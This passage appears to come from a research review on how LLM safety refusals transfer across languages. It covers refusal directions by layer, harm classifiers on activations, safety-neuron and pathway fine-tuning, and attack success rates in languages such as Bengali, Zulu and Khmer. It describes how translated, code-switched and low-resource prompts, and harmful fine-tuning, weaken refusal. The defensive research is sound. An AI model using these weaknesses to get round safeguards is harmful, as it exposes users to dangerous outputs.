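Ivanova also found that the refusal signal can appear at different depths in different languages. At layer 30, which she used for English, the Bashkir direction was unrelated to the English one. The two were more alike at about layers 35 to 40, while the Tajik direction most resembled the English one at about layers 20 to 25. Oppong and colleagues drew their main results from one layer, so they may have missed signals in other layers.

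Refusal may have worked better in Belarusian because it is closely related to Russian and uses the same alphabet. Tajik speakers can largely understand Persian, but Tajik is written in Cyrillic letters and Persian in Arabic ones. How closely a held-out language resembles one the model knows may therefore matter more in writing than in speech. This is only a guess based on one model and three languages. Ivanova checked the Google translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, so the Bashkir ones are the least certain.

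### Matched prompts and the lowest-resource languages

In the study by Aziz and colleagues, differences in topic and style between harmful and harmless prompts may have made harm too easy to detect. According to Ivanova, the original English versions of the harmful prompts come from safety test sets, while those of the harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Minionese is a harder test because it uses harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones.

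Ifebi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' activations in each language to separate Minionese's harmful prompts from their benign counterparts. It worked well in moderately resourced languages such as Turkish and Hindi, even though the models often answered harmful prompts in them. In Yoruba and Zulu, which have some of the least text, it did little better than chance in the models' later layers.

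They also classified the failures layer by layer. In most cases, both the harm signal and the refusal signal were weak, and no failure came from the refusal signal alone, which suggests a mixture of recognition and action failures. They conclude that a remedy for the lowest-resource languages has to improve how models detect harm rather than the refusal that follows. If so, refusals learned from English and Korean would do little for Zulu.

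### Training the parts that languages share

Two studies used what they found inside models to decide which parameters to train. Both trained on English refusals and translations of them.

In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons, small units within the model, that mattered more for harmful prompts than for ordinary ones. English and other languages shared some of these "safety neurons." The model tended to be safer in languages that shared more of them with English, though it may also know those languages better.

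The researchers then trained only the English safety neurons, less than 0.6% of the model's parameters, on 802 English prompts paired with refusals and their translations. To test transfer, they left one language out of training at a time. For Llama 3.1, the average attack success rate across five held-out languages (Thai, Afrikaans, Korean, Nepali and Bengali) fell from 31.0% to 5.8% on one test set and from 41.2% to 9.7% on another.

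Refusal carried over to Bengali, the most vulnerable of the five languages, where the rates fell from 65.7% to 12.8% and from 72.9% to 15.2%. Including Bengali examples in training still helped, with Llama's rates at only 0.6% and 6.0%.

Choosing the right neurons also helped, but less than the choice of languages. With the same multilingual data, training the safety neurons cut Llama's attack success rate on AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful requests, from 30.2% to 0.2%, while training random neurons cut it to 5.2%. English data alone was unreliable, lowering Llama's rate to 7.2% but raising Gemma 2's from 7.8% to 42.9%. So shared safety neurons across languages do not mean that developers can train on English alone.

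In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained connected groups of neurons, or "pathways", which also made up less than 1% of the parameters. Across five languages, each held out in turn, Gemma 2's average attack success rate fell from 3.7% to 0.7% on AdvBench-x and from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail. Gemma 2 was already fairly safe in these languages, so it had less room to improve than Llama.

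Zhang and colleagues trained selected neurons in the model's attention components, which pass information between tokens. Miao and colleagues froze those components and trained feed-forward ones, which process each token separately. Both methods worked, so neither study is likely to have found the only route by which refusal carries over.

There are also reasons for some caution about the exact figures. Before either study trained Llama 3.1, its attack success rate in Bengali on AdvBench-x was 72.9% in the first study and 40.1% in the second, although both used GPT-4o as the judge. Zhang and colleagues also appear to have swapped the labels of the two test sets in their table of held-out results. Neither study's held-out results include benign prompts, so some of the gains may be over-refusal.

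Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* that harmful fine-tuning in one language weakens refusal in others too.

### Would code-switched training use the same route?

Code-switched prompts may cause a different failure from fully translated ones. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that mixing languages disrupts a model's ability to identify a prompt's language, regardless of how well the model represents the prompt's harmfulness. If so, code-switched training might restore refusal of mixed prompts but do little for prompts written entirely in Khmer.

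This account is based on the answers, which were often unsafe at every resource level, rather than on the activations, because the main analysis of internals used translated prompts. A simpler explanation is that when only the harmful words are translated, the text left in English is mostly harmless, and the model processes English best.

A developer could measure harmfulness scores before and after code-switched training to see how the training affects refusal. Suppose the training prompts mix English and Korean, and the test uses matched harmful and benign prompts in Khmer. If the scores rise for the harmful prompts but not the benign ones, the training has improved recognition of harm in Khmer. If the scores stay the same but the model refuses more of the harmful prompts, the training has probably strengthened the link between harm and refusal, which would be the more encouraging result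 for other languages. If refusals of the benign prompts rise just as much, the model has only learned to refuse prompts in Khmer, whether or not they are harmful.
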